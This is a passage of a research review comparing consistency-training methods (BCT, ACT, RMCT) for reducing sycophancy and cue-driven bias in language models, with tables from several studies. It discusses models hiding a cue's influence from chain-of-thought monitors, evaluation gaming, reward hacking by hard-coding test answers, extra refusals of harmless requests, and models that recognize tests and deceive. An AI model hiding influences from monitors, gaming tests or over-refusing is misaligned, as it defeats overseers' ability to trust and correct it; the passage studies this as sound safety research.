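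To find out which kind BCT removes, Chua and colleagues reviewed 971 chains of thought on MMLU questions. They chose MMLU because they could not judge the answers themselves but could judge whether the reasoning was coherent. They set aside the chains of thought that had not followed the cue. They scored the other 439 for coherence from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them, and counted a 4 or 5 as coherent. The percentages below are shares of all the responses reviewed for each model.

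| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Coherent biased reasoning (%) | Incoherent biased reasoning (%) | Responses reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.2 | 24.1 | 363 |
| After self-training (control) | 21.9 | 24.7 | 313 |
| After BCT | 15.1 | 20.8 | 295 |

BCT reduced coherent biased reasoning by 44% but incoherent biased reasoning by only 14%. This is encouraging because the coherent cases are the ones human reviewers would miss.

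Self-training on clean prompts accounts for 5 of the 12 points, though. The gap between this control and BCT is 6.8 points, with a 95% interval of very roughly 1 to 13, so the size of BCT's own contribution is uncertain. Some of the 15.1% that remains after BCT is presumably ordinary error. Without a cue, GPT-3.5-Turbo picked a given wrong option about 12.5% of the time in the main experiments, and some of those mistakes would come with a coherent argument.

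### Training on answers without reasoning

A model trained on clean chains of thought might learn only to write text that looks like clean reasoning. In an experiment relevant to this concern, Chua and colleagues added cues only to prompts with direct answers, so the training targets for cued prompts contained no reasoning to imitate. About 5% of the data was ordinary reasoning on clean prompts, which kept the model able to reason step by step. Because direct answers are short, they used 17,000 examples instead of 10,000 to keep the amount of text the same.

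Even so, this model's average BRR ratio on the eight held-out biases was 0.70 when it reasoned step by step, compared with 0.62 for the full method. The 3.3-point gap in BRR is small but statistically significant, and the full method did better on every bias except the positional one. Chua and colleagues infer that similar mechanisms produce biased answers and biased reasoning. The result suggests that most of BCT's benefit doesn't depend on copying reasoning that looks unbiased.

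### How often models mentioned a cue in 2024

The biased reasoning rate measures unfaithfulness only if the model does not mention the cue. A model that says it is deferring to the user is still sycophantic, but its explanation is accurate. Chua and colleagues therefore read 1,040 responses that followed a cue, taken from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the control model and the BCT model and covering every bias.

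For seven of the nine biases, none of the responses examined from the three models mentioned the cue's influence. When the cue was a suggested answer, 4% of responses mentioned its influence before training, 4% did for the control and 0% did after BCT. When the cue was an argument for a wrong option, the rates were 4%, 14% and 6%. Each percentage is based on 42 to 85 responses, so small differences could easily be chance. The fall from 4% to zero, for example, is the difference between about three responses out of 84 and none out of 42.

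The definition of a mention was also strict. A response that discussed the supplied argument but claimed to assess it objectively did not count, because the model had not admitted that the argument decided its answer. By this standard, GPT-3.5-Turbo almost never acknowledged a cue before training, so BCT could not have lowered the rate by much. On arguments, the control's mention rate was 14% and the BCT model's was 6%. This difference is a weak hint, and the only one in this data, that training on wrapped prompts might discourage mentions.

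### Why copying a clean answer can teach silence

A clean prompt contains no cue, so a BCT target never mentions one. Suppose a user suggests B, and the model would naturally reply that B can't be right because it contradicts the second premise. That reply is honest and resists the suggestion, but BCT makes it less likely because the clean answer doesn't mention what the user thinks. Imran and colleagues argue that this can teach a model to leave cues out of its reasoning in general, even when they still affect the answer.

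Hidden influence would largely stop being a problem if a model gave its clean answer to every wrapped prompt. But BCT on suggested answers left GPT-3.5-Turbo with almost two thirds of its average susceptibility to other biases, and a reader would most want the reasoning to show a bias's influence when it still affects the answer.

This matters most to people who monitor reasoning, either by reading it or by having another model flag suspicious passages. Imran and colleagues mention monitoring for prompt injection. If an agent writes that it will follow an instruction in a document, a monitor has a chance to stop it. The paper also mentions evaluation gaming, in which a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. If a model writes that a request looks like a safety test and then refuses, researchers know not to treat the refusal as evidence of its ordinary behavior. Training that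 removed the remark but kept the test-dependent refusal would leave them worse informed.

Imran and colleagues make the same argument against ACT, since pulling the model's internal state towards its state on a clean prompt also discourages it from discussing the cue. They tested only BCT, so their objection to ACT remains theoretical.

### How rate matching works

In rate matching (RMCT), the alternative that Imran and colleagues propose, the reward depends only on a chosen behavior, which in their experiments is picking the cued option. For each question, the procedure is:

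1. Sample 128 responses to the clean prompt and 128 to the wrapped prompt.
2. Classify each response. T is 1 if the final answer is the cued option and 0 if it isn't.
3. Compute the share of responses with T = 1 for each prompt. Call this share p for the wrapped prompt and p_ref for the clean one.
4. Give each response to the wrapped prompt the reward r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p).
5. Update the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the responses in a group with one another, plus a penalty for moving too far from a fixed reference model.

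Suppose the model picks the cued option in 40% of its responses to the wrapped prompt and 5% of its responses to the clean one. A response that follows the cue gets a reward of −(0.40 − 0.05)(1 − 0.40) = −0.21, and any other response gets −(0.40 − 0.05)(0 − 0.40) = +0.14. These rewards average zero across responses to the wrapped prompt, so training only shifts probability from responses that follow the cue to those that don't.

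If p later falls to 0.02, below the clean rate, the signs reverse and picking the cued option earns a small positive reward. RMCT therefore doesn't teach the model to avoid whatever the user suggests. The rewards also shrink as the two rates approach each other, although standard GRPO would cancel much of that effect by dividing rewards by their spread within the group.

The reward depends only on the final letter, so a response that discusses the user's suggestion and rejects it receives as much as one that never mentions it. Training can still affect mentions indirectly if responses that follow the cue mention it at a different rate from those that don't. Suppose 40 of 100 responses to the wrapped prompt follow the cue and receive −0.21 each, while the other 60 receive 0.14 each. If 60% of both groups mention the cue, the rewards on the responses that mention it add up to 24 × (−0.21) +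 36 × 0.14 = 0. If 36 of the 40 followers mention it but only 30 of the other 60 do, the sum is −3.36, and training will tend to make mentions rarer. Imran and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend rewarding only outcomes, never features of the reasoning. However, Drori and colleagues showed in 2025 that training on outputs alone can still make the reasoning look safer than it is.

RMCT can also work without a clean prompt, using the average rate over several versions of a request as the target. This would suit the positional bias, but Imran and colleagues have only tested RMCT with the clean prompt as the reference.

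### Testing both methods on very hard questions

Imran and colleagues compared BCT and RMCT on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which they told to reason step by step, and GPT OSS 20B, which does so by default. For training, they took questions from LogiQA and HellaSwag and added a short argument for a wrong option. Another model wrote the argument, and the prompt presented it as someone else's argument that the user had read. The prompt also asked the model being trained to answer truthfully and not let the argument bias it.

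They then tested six of the biases from Chua and colleagues on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. For every question, they sampled one answer with the cue and one without. The towards-bias switch rate is the share of questions on which the model picked the cued option only when the cue was present. They counted how many of those switched answers contained any text that wouldn't make sense without the cue.

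They plotted the rates as bars and described the changes in the text by direction and statistical significance, as follows:

| Measure | Model | BCT | RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, trained bias | GPT OSS 20B | Fell, more than with RMCT | Fell |
| Switching, trained bias | Llama 3.1 8B | Fell, more than with RMCT | Fell |
| Switching, average of five other biases | GPT OSS 20B | No significant change | Fell |
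| Switching, average of five other biases | Llama 3.1 8B | Fell | Fell by about as much |
| Mentions, trained bias | GPT OSS 20B | Fell | Fell |
| Mentions, trained bias | Llama 3.1 8B | Fell | No significant fall |
| Mentions, average of five other biases | GPT OSS 20B | Fell | Rose |
| Mentions, average of five other biases | Llama 3.1 8B | Fell | No significant fall |

BCT was better than RMCT at removing the bias it trained on. On the other biases, RMCT matched BCT on Llama and beat it on GPT OSS 20B, while suppressing mentions of the cue much less. The most worrying result is that, with unfamiliar cues, GPT OSS 20B switched to the cued option about as often after BCT as before, but mentioned the cue less when it did.

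BCT's average on GPT OSS 20B was worse mainly because of the post hoc bias. In this test, the prompt presents a wrong answer as the model's own earlier reply, and training made the model significantly more likely to stick with it. The failure isn't inherent to the method, since BCT had reduced the same bias by about a quarter on GPT-3.5-Turbo. The newer experiment trained on arguments instead of suggestions, and the post hoc bias was its only test with more than one turn. Perhaps a model that has learned not to comment on odd material in its context also becomes less likely to reject an earlier answer, but nobody has tested that.

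RMCT largely preserves the mention rate, but it too reduced mentions in one case, on the trained bias with GPT OSS 20B. The indirect pressure described above is a likely cause, since a model that follows an argument will often repeat parts of it. RMCT also lowered the rate in a further experiment that trained on arguments and wrongly labeled examples together, though much less than BCT did.

### Controls, noise and cost

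For each method, Imran and colleagues trained a control in which both prompts were clean. The BCT control mentioned cues about as often as the starting model, so the fall in mentions comes from pairing wrapped prompts with clean answers, not from fine-tuning in general. The controls also switched answers more often on the trained bias than the models trained with cues did.

Accuracy on clean prompts was low throughout. Llama answered 13% of the questions correctly before training, 16% after BCT and 18% after RMCT. For GPT OSS 20B, the figures were 11%, 14% and 10%. These differences are within the margin of error. Such low scores mean that the models were often guessing, and two guesses at the same question can differ by chance.

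The switch rate includes these chance switches. If a model picks the cued option 5% of the time with or without the cue, it will still switch to that option on nearly 5% of questions (0.95 × 0.05) and away from it equally often. If it picks the option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without, it will switch to it on 38% of questions and away on 3%. Imran and colleagues found few switches away from the cued option compared with switches to it, which suggests that the cue caused most of the switching.

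Answers that switch by chance could still distort the mention rate, because training changes which answers are in the sample. For example, if the cue caused 35 of 40 switches, and the model mentions the cue in 60% of those 35 and 20% of the other five, the overall rate is 55%. If training then removes 30 of the switches the cue caused and changes nothing else, the rate drops to 40%. This would make the model look more secretive, even though it still mentions the cue at the same rate within each group.

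This could explain part of BCT's effect on the trained bias, where it removed the most switching. It doesn't explain the results on other biases very well. On those biases, BCT and RMCT reduced Llama's switching by about the same amount, but only BCT significantly reduced mentions. On GPT OSS 20B, mentions fell even though the average switch rate did not. The evidence for obfuscation therefore seems fairly good for these two models, though the exact size of the effect is unclear.

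The count of mentions also includes passing references that a monitor would notice only if it already knew what the cue was. Imran and colleagues think the count therefore overstates how useful the reasoning would be to a real monitor. If so, BCT may destroy less useful information than the drop in mentions suggests.

RMCT used only 64 questions, whereas BCT needs 2,000 or more, but it does not reduce computing. It required 16,384 responses of up to 20,480 tokens each, while BCT used 4,096 responses, half of them for ordinary instructions. RMCT is therefore attractive when questions are scarce and computing is plentiful, which is unusual in language model training.

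### A shortcut in matching rates

RMCT rewards only the final letter, so it doesn't constrain the reasoning. However, a model that always answers D would also leave RMCT with nothing to correct. The penalty for diverging from the reference model discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

Gupta and colleagues found a mild version of the problem in October 2026, when they trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on the same data. RMCT transferred best to five new kinds of cue on both models, but the Gemma model trained with it answered D on 54% of clean questions. When they adjusted the baseline by shifting the original model's letter frequencies to roughly match the trained model's, RMCT's improvement on new cues was close to BCT's on Gemma but still clearly larger on Llama. The models answered with only a letter, without reasoning, so the comparison can't show whether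 any of the four methods trains a model to hide cues.

After training, the remaining influence of cues still passes through a few attention heads that earlier work had identified as carrying cues to the answer. When Gupta and colleagues replaced those heads' activations in the trained model with the values from the clean prompt, they corrected between 60% and 91% of the remaining errors caused by cues. Doing the same with random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. A developer with access to activations might be able to monitor these heads for cues that the reasoning leaves out, but Gupta and colleagues did not build such a monitor.

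### Rewarding the model for mentioning a cue

RMCT avoids punishing a model for mentioning the cue, but it doesn't encourage mentions. Imran and colleagues note that developers could add a reward for mentioning a detected cue to the method's existing reward. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) propose a related method for models that exploit unintended ways of earning reward during reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning begins, they fine-tune the model to acknowledge when a cue has influenced it.

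This approach suits cases where developers can't remove the influence but can act on a warning. It doesn't by itself give users the right answer, since an answer that copies the user's mistake is still wrong when the model discloses the copying. It would therefore work better alongside consistency training than as a replacement for it.

### How far the two papers conflict

Chua and colleagues mostly measure how often a cue sways the model. Imran and colleagues add how often the model mentions the cue when that happens. A reader who relies on the reasoning needs both figures, because what misleads is an influence that goes unmentioned:

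share of misleading responses = share swayed × (1 − mention rate among those swayed)

Suppose a cue sways a model on 40% of questions and the model mentions the cue in half of those cases, so its reasoning misleads on 20% of questions. If training reduces the share swayed to 10% and the mention rate to one in ten, the reasoning misleads on 9%. The model is now less likely to mention the cue when swayed, but its reasoning misleads readers less than half as often. BCT's large effect on suggested answers in 2024 probably reduced misleading reasoning in the same way. GPT-3.5-Turbo hardly ever mentioned that cue before training, so nearly all of the reduction in sway was also a reduction in misleading reasoning.

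If the cue still sways the model on 40% of questions after training, but the model mentions it in only one in ten of those cases, the reasoning misleads on 36% of questions. BCT's results on GPT OSS 20B with unfamiliar cues look more like this. The model's silence about cues transferred to new biases better than its resistance to them did. Chua and colleagues had hoped that BCT would make reasoning more faithful even for biases nobody had anticipated, and these results conflict with that hope.

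The papers also differ in the model, the training cue, the difficulty of the questions and the definition of a mention. Chua and colleagues required the model to come close to admitting that the cue influenced its answer, while Imran and colleagues counted any reference to the cue. Much of the discussion that BCT suppressed in 2026 may not have counted as a mention under the stricter standard. Reporting how often a cue sways the model without a mention, as a share of all responses and under both definitions, would settle most of this.

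It would also be useful to count how often the model mentions the cue after BCT on direct answers. This version does not directly train what the model writes about a cue in its reasoning, takes far less compute than RMCT, and kept most of the transfer to other biases on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Chua and colleagues did not include it when they counted mentions, and Imran and colleagues did not train a model this way.

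## When the clean answer is flawed or the context matters

BCT and ACT rest on the assumptions that the model behaves well on the clean prompt and that the added text shouldn't change the response. A developer makes both assumptions when building the training pairs, and the losses can't detect a mistake in either.

### Copying a bad reference

Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate of m_clean on clean prompts and m_wrapped on wrapped ones. Perfect consistency training would bring the second rate to the first, so misbehavior on wrapped prompts would change by

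m_clean − m_wrapped.

If a jailbreak raises a model's compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 60%, consistency training brings it back down to 2%. But if a model gives dangerous advice 50% of the time when asked plainly and 20% of the time when the user mentions a child in the house, training on those pairs would raise the second rate to 50%.

Consistency training can teach a model to repeat the flaws in its clean answers, so Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreak pairs in which the model refused the clean request. The sycophancy recipe has no such filter, so if an update makes a model worse at algebra, newly generated BCT targets will contain the new errors.

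A developer might occasionally want to use the worse behavior as the reference. If a model games evaluations by behaving better in them than in normal use, training it to act in evaluations as it normally does would make them more informative. Ordinary safety training would then have to reduce the misbehavior.

### 108 deliberately flawed models

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested what consistency training does to a model that is already flawed. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in four controlled ways and measured the misbehavior before and after consistency training. For each of the four faults, they used five models of 7B to 20B parameters with five random seeds each and two 70B models with one seed each, for a total of 108 flawed models.

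| Fault | What the fine-tuning taught | Average rate before consistency training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flawed scoring, for example by hard-coding the answers to a program's tests | 76 |
| Emergent misalignment | Giving subtly risky financial advice, which leads to bad answers on unrelated questions | 18 |
| Spurious correlation | Predicting a good rating whenever a restaurant review mentions "ambiance" | 40 |
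| Sycophancy | Confirming the user's answer to a greatest-common-divisor problem | 78 |

The sycophancy data had only about 20 examples, and the user was right in all of them, but the models still learned to confirm wrong answers.

Five of the seven methods make a model agree with its own samples, without pairing clean and wrapped prompts. Each produces a set of answers, and ordinary fine-tuning follows:

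- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average log-probability per token.
- Diverse decoding produces three answers with different sampling procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- Multi-view consistency asks for a plain answer, a step-by-step answer and one in a structured data format. It keeps the plain answer if GPT-4o mini judges that it agrees with at least one of the others.
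- Self-refinement has the model write a draft and then improve it.
- Self-rewarding has the model score its answer from 0 to 5, then trains on the answer with the score in front.

The other two are versions of BCT and ACT. A control, greedy self-training, trains the model on its most likely answer with no scoring or filtering. The table gives the average change in each fault for the 7B to 20B models, in percentage points. Negative numbers are improvements.

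| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
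| Greedy self-training (control) | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Results varied a lot between runs, often by more than the average change, so Africa and Mani mainly report the share of runs in which each fault became less common. Across all seven methods, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs, reward hacking in 63%, spurious correlation in 50% and sycophancy in 25%. They give the total as 602 runs, but their statistical tables add up to 682, because ACT and BCT had 80 runs each rather than 80 combined.

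The 25% for sycophancy is far below chance, but the test counts an unchanged run as a failure to improve. This matters because the sycophancy rate starts near 80% on average and can't exceed 100%.

The average rise also seems to come mostly from one model. With the five own-sample methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no chat training, and fell by 0.2 points on the Instruct version. The average rise over all five small models was about 4.1 points. If the runs were spread evenly across the models, the other three rose by about 0.3 points on average.

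Scale also changed the results. Africa and Mani tested the two 70B models only with the own-sample methods. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may exploit scoring more coherently, which would make the behavior more stable. These results are preliminary, with one seed per model, but they mean that consistency training doesn't always reduce reward hacking.

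### Doubts about the BCT and ACT results

BCT and ACT produced the largest changes, but they may have damaged the models. Average MMLU accuracy was 25.7% after BCT and 28.2% after ACT, compared with about 52% after the other methods. Guessing gives 25%. The BCT models scored 1.5% on GPQA, a four-option science test, which is so far below chance that many of their answers were probably unreadable.

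A model that can't answer questions also can't do much reward hacking. Africa and Mani describe the pattern as trading capability for safety, but that description seems too favorable if the models had stopped working. Their emergent misalignment score is less affected by this problem because it excludes incoherent answers.

The MMLU figures are also inconsistent. A second table covers only the own-sample runs and lists Mistral 7B at 24.9% and GPT OSS 20B at 28.5%. Those methods can't have averaged 52% with hardly any variation if two of the five models scored at or near chance. The collapse after BCT and ACT could therefore be partly an error in measurement or reporting.

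The 10-point rise in sycophancy after BCT is also not statistically significant. Sycophancy fell in 7 of 20 runs after BCT but in only 2 of 20 after ACT, which is much stronger evidence.

The general safety results are similarly confusing. StrongREJECT measures compliance with harmful requests, so higher scores are worse. After consistency training, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Africa and Mani interpret the scores correctly in their main text, but they treat the rise as an improvement in one passage of the appendix. However, the near-zero starting scores may only mean that the flawed models gave replies too poor to help anyone.

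### Where the effects might come from

The obvious explanation is that these methods select the wrong answers. If a method draws k answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the outcome depends on

η(s) = P(answer is misaligned | its score is s).

Africa and Mani prove that selecting answers by score makes a fault more common if the fault's rate rises with the score, and less common if it falls. Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones are misaligned. A random answer is misaligned 50% of the time. The best of three answers has a high score unless all three score low, which happens 1/8 of the time, so it is misaligned 7/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 40% = 57.5% of the time.

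In most of the measured cases, η was almost flat across the range of scores. For diverse decoding on reward hacking with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, it stayed between 47% and 56%. Selection could therefore have had only a small effect.

Results on Llama 3.1 8B with different numbers of candidates were consistent with this. Self-rewarding reduced reward hacking by 22% with one candidate, when there was nothing to select from, and by 0% with eight. Diverse decoding reduced it by 14.6% with one candidate but increased it by 9.8% with two.

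Africa and Mani then replaced half of the training answers with answers from another model. The reduction in reward hacking grew from 19.5% to 39.0% when the replacements came from the original 8B model, but shrank from 24.9% to 2.4% when they came from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The first result is unsurprising because the original model had never learned to hack, but neither had the 70B model, which makes the second result harder to explain.

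These figures are rough. The 19.5% and 24.9% both describe training with no answers replaced, so they should be equal. The starting rate is also uncertain. It is 22.8% in these tests but about 76% in a worked example with the same model. The changes are probably relative, since a rate of 22.8% can't fall by 39 points.

Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in the data introduced when the model labels its own prompts. If P is the model's ordinary distribution of answers to a prompt and Q is the distribution of the training answers, the shift is

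Δ = average over prompts of KL(Q ‖ P).

Greedy self-training changes the data in this way without selection, because it always takes the most likely answer. It reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, a larger reduction than three of the five own-sample methods achieved. This is good evidence that selection isn't necessary, but weaker evidence that the shift causes the reduction, since the experiments don't show that a larger Δ goes with a larger effect. Africa and Mani leave a complete causal account to later work.

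They explain sycophancy differently. They attribute the rise to scoring, selection or refinement, because four of the five own-sample methods raised sycophancy on average and greedy self-training didn't. But the two largest rises among the five came from self-refinement and self-rewarding, which didn't choose among candidates in the main experiments. Diverse decoding did choose among candidates, and it slightly reduced sycophancy. Only multi-view consistency was significantly worse than the control in direct comparisons.

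They also suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a stable habit, whereas reward hacking takes many forms and breaks down under consistency training. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise. As further evidence, they found that answers from an 8B and a 70B model diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. However, this measures how much two models differ, not how stable one model's behavior is when the prompt changes.

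### Why the sycophancy results conflict

Chua et al. and Irpan et al. reduced sycophancy with the same family of methods that seems to have increased it in Africa and Mani's experiments. Africa and Mani attribute the conflict to the source of the reference answers. Chua et al. and Irpan et al. took theirs from ordinary chat models answering exam questions with no opinion in the prompt, while Africa and Mani took theirs from models they had just trained to agree with users.

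That fits the own-sample methods, where the model's agreement with a user can become the training answer. It fits BCT and ACT less well. In the example pair, the clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so it contains no answer from the user for the model to confirm. A model that can do the arithmetic would answer 7, and learning to copy that answer should make it less sycophantic.

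The implementation of the two losses may matter more. According to the appendix, both losses compare the text that the prompts share at the end. But one prompt in this pair ends with the two numbers and the other with "Is this right?", so they share almost nothing there except closing markers. If the software lined up tokens by their distance from the end, it trained the model to treat unrelated words alike, which could also explain the damage to general ability. Running the original BCT recipe, with sampled clean answers, on the same models would show whether the reference or the implementation was at fault.

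For now, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that making a model's answers agree improves its behavior, but it is weak evidence that BCT makes a normal chat model more sycophantic. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy by other means before consistency training and retesting for safety afterwards. Both steps seem sensible whatever caused the rise.

### Learning to ignore too much

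Even when the clean answer is perfect, consistency training does harm if the added text matters. Chua and colleagues tested for this with tasks that require repeating a user's mistake, such as copying a flawed sentence exactly. After BCT, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on these tasks fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, a drop of 7.4 points, compared with 1.4 points on ordinary held-out questions. A model that has learned to ignore a user's errors will presumably be worse at reproducing one on request.

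The model's MT-Bench score hardly changed, with or without the added instruction data, but such a broad test can miss a specific loss like the one on the copying tasks.

Consistency training has had other side effects of the same kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused more harmless requests after BCT against jailbreaks. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, MLPCT against harmful personas also lowered the scores of benign personas.

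One of the training pairs in Africa and Mani shows how hard it can be to decide what is irrelevant. In the clean prompt, a user with a small emergency fund asks whether to leave it in a savings account. The wrapped prompt adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. Training the model to ignore that sentence is defensible for an emergency fund, because the money must be available at short notice. But for most other savings, a good adviser would want to know how much risk the client will accept.

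Now suppose the user instead adds, "I lost my job this morning." The advice should change, because this may be the emergency the fund was for. But BCT would still compute −log p(clean answer | wrapped prompt) and train the model to answer as though the user still had a job. The loss would fall smoothly, and the model would pass a test built from similar pairs. Only a person, or another model following a person's instructions, can decide whether an added sentence is pressure to ignore or information that should change the answer.

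### Self-consistency as a general goal

Pres and colleagues want developers to train for consistency much more widely, and their framework has room for answers that should change. They define

φ = 1[R(inputs) → S(outputs)] − 1,

which is 0 when the rule holds and −1 when it doesn't. R is a relation between prompts and S is the relation that their answers should then have. For sycophancy, R holds when two prompts ask the same thing but reveal different preferences, and S requires answers with the same meaning. For the lost job, S would require the second answer to take the news into account. Pres and colleagues call the first kind of rule an invariance and the second an equivariance.

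They extend this to a model's descriptions of itself. A model that predicts a 70% chance of answering a question correctly should be right in about 70% of its attempts, and one that predicts it would refuse a certain request should refuse it. Training can change the description to fit the behavior or the behavior to fit the description, and they expect progress on one to help the other.

One objection is that this only moves the difficulty into writing R and S. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two answers are consistent is easier than writing a consistent answer, and that language models can do much of the judging. That is often true, but a rule can easily be wrong, as one of their own examples shows. For factual questions, they require a model to give contradictory verdicts on contradictory statements. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Melbourne is the capital of Australia"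 contradict each other, but both are false, so a model that correctly rejected both would break the rule.

They also expect that a model might avoid contradictions by becoming overcautious. To prevent this, as with other trivial solutions, they would keep an ordinary training loss alongside the consistency term or limit how far training moves the model from its starting point. Gemini's extra refusals suggest the concern is realistic, though those refusals came from training data made up entirely of refusals.

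Consistency might also make a model worse at tasks that benefit from responding flexibly to context. Pres and colleagues accept this and leave the size of the loss as an open question. They argue that in high-stakes work, a model that reliably explains its own behavior could be worth some lost accuracy. That trade is reasonable for consistent explanations, but it doesn't help much in the case of the lost job, where ignoring context makes the answer worse and no easier to check.

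One objection is that researchers have often built such structure into models by hand, only for larger general-purpose models to make it unnecessary. Pres and colleagues answer that their rules apply to behavior, not architecture. Sycophancy has persisted in large models, which supports their answer, but nobody has shown that one general consistency objective works better than separate fixes for separate faults.

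Consistency training also doesn't remove the cause of a fault. If other training still rewards a model for pleasing users, the model might resist suggestions in the formats used for consistency training but keep flattering users elsewhere. A developer could leave the deployed model unchanged and use a consistency-trained copy only for diagnosis, investigating cases where the two disagree, but this wouldn't protect users.

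The most speculative objection, which Pres and colleagues acknowledge, is that strong pressure to be consistent everywhere could favor a stable internal representation of what the model is and how people treat it. A model with bad aims could use that representation to recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. They reply that a model trained to describe itself accurately should be easier to oversee and might report an intention to deceive.

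That reply depends on the training correcting the deception. If a model deceives consistently and describes itself as honest in every case the training covers, a check on visible behavior may find nothing to correct. Africa and Mani didn't test deceptive models, but they expect deception to be a coherent, goal-directed fault, the kind that, on their account, consistency training is more likely to strengthen.
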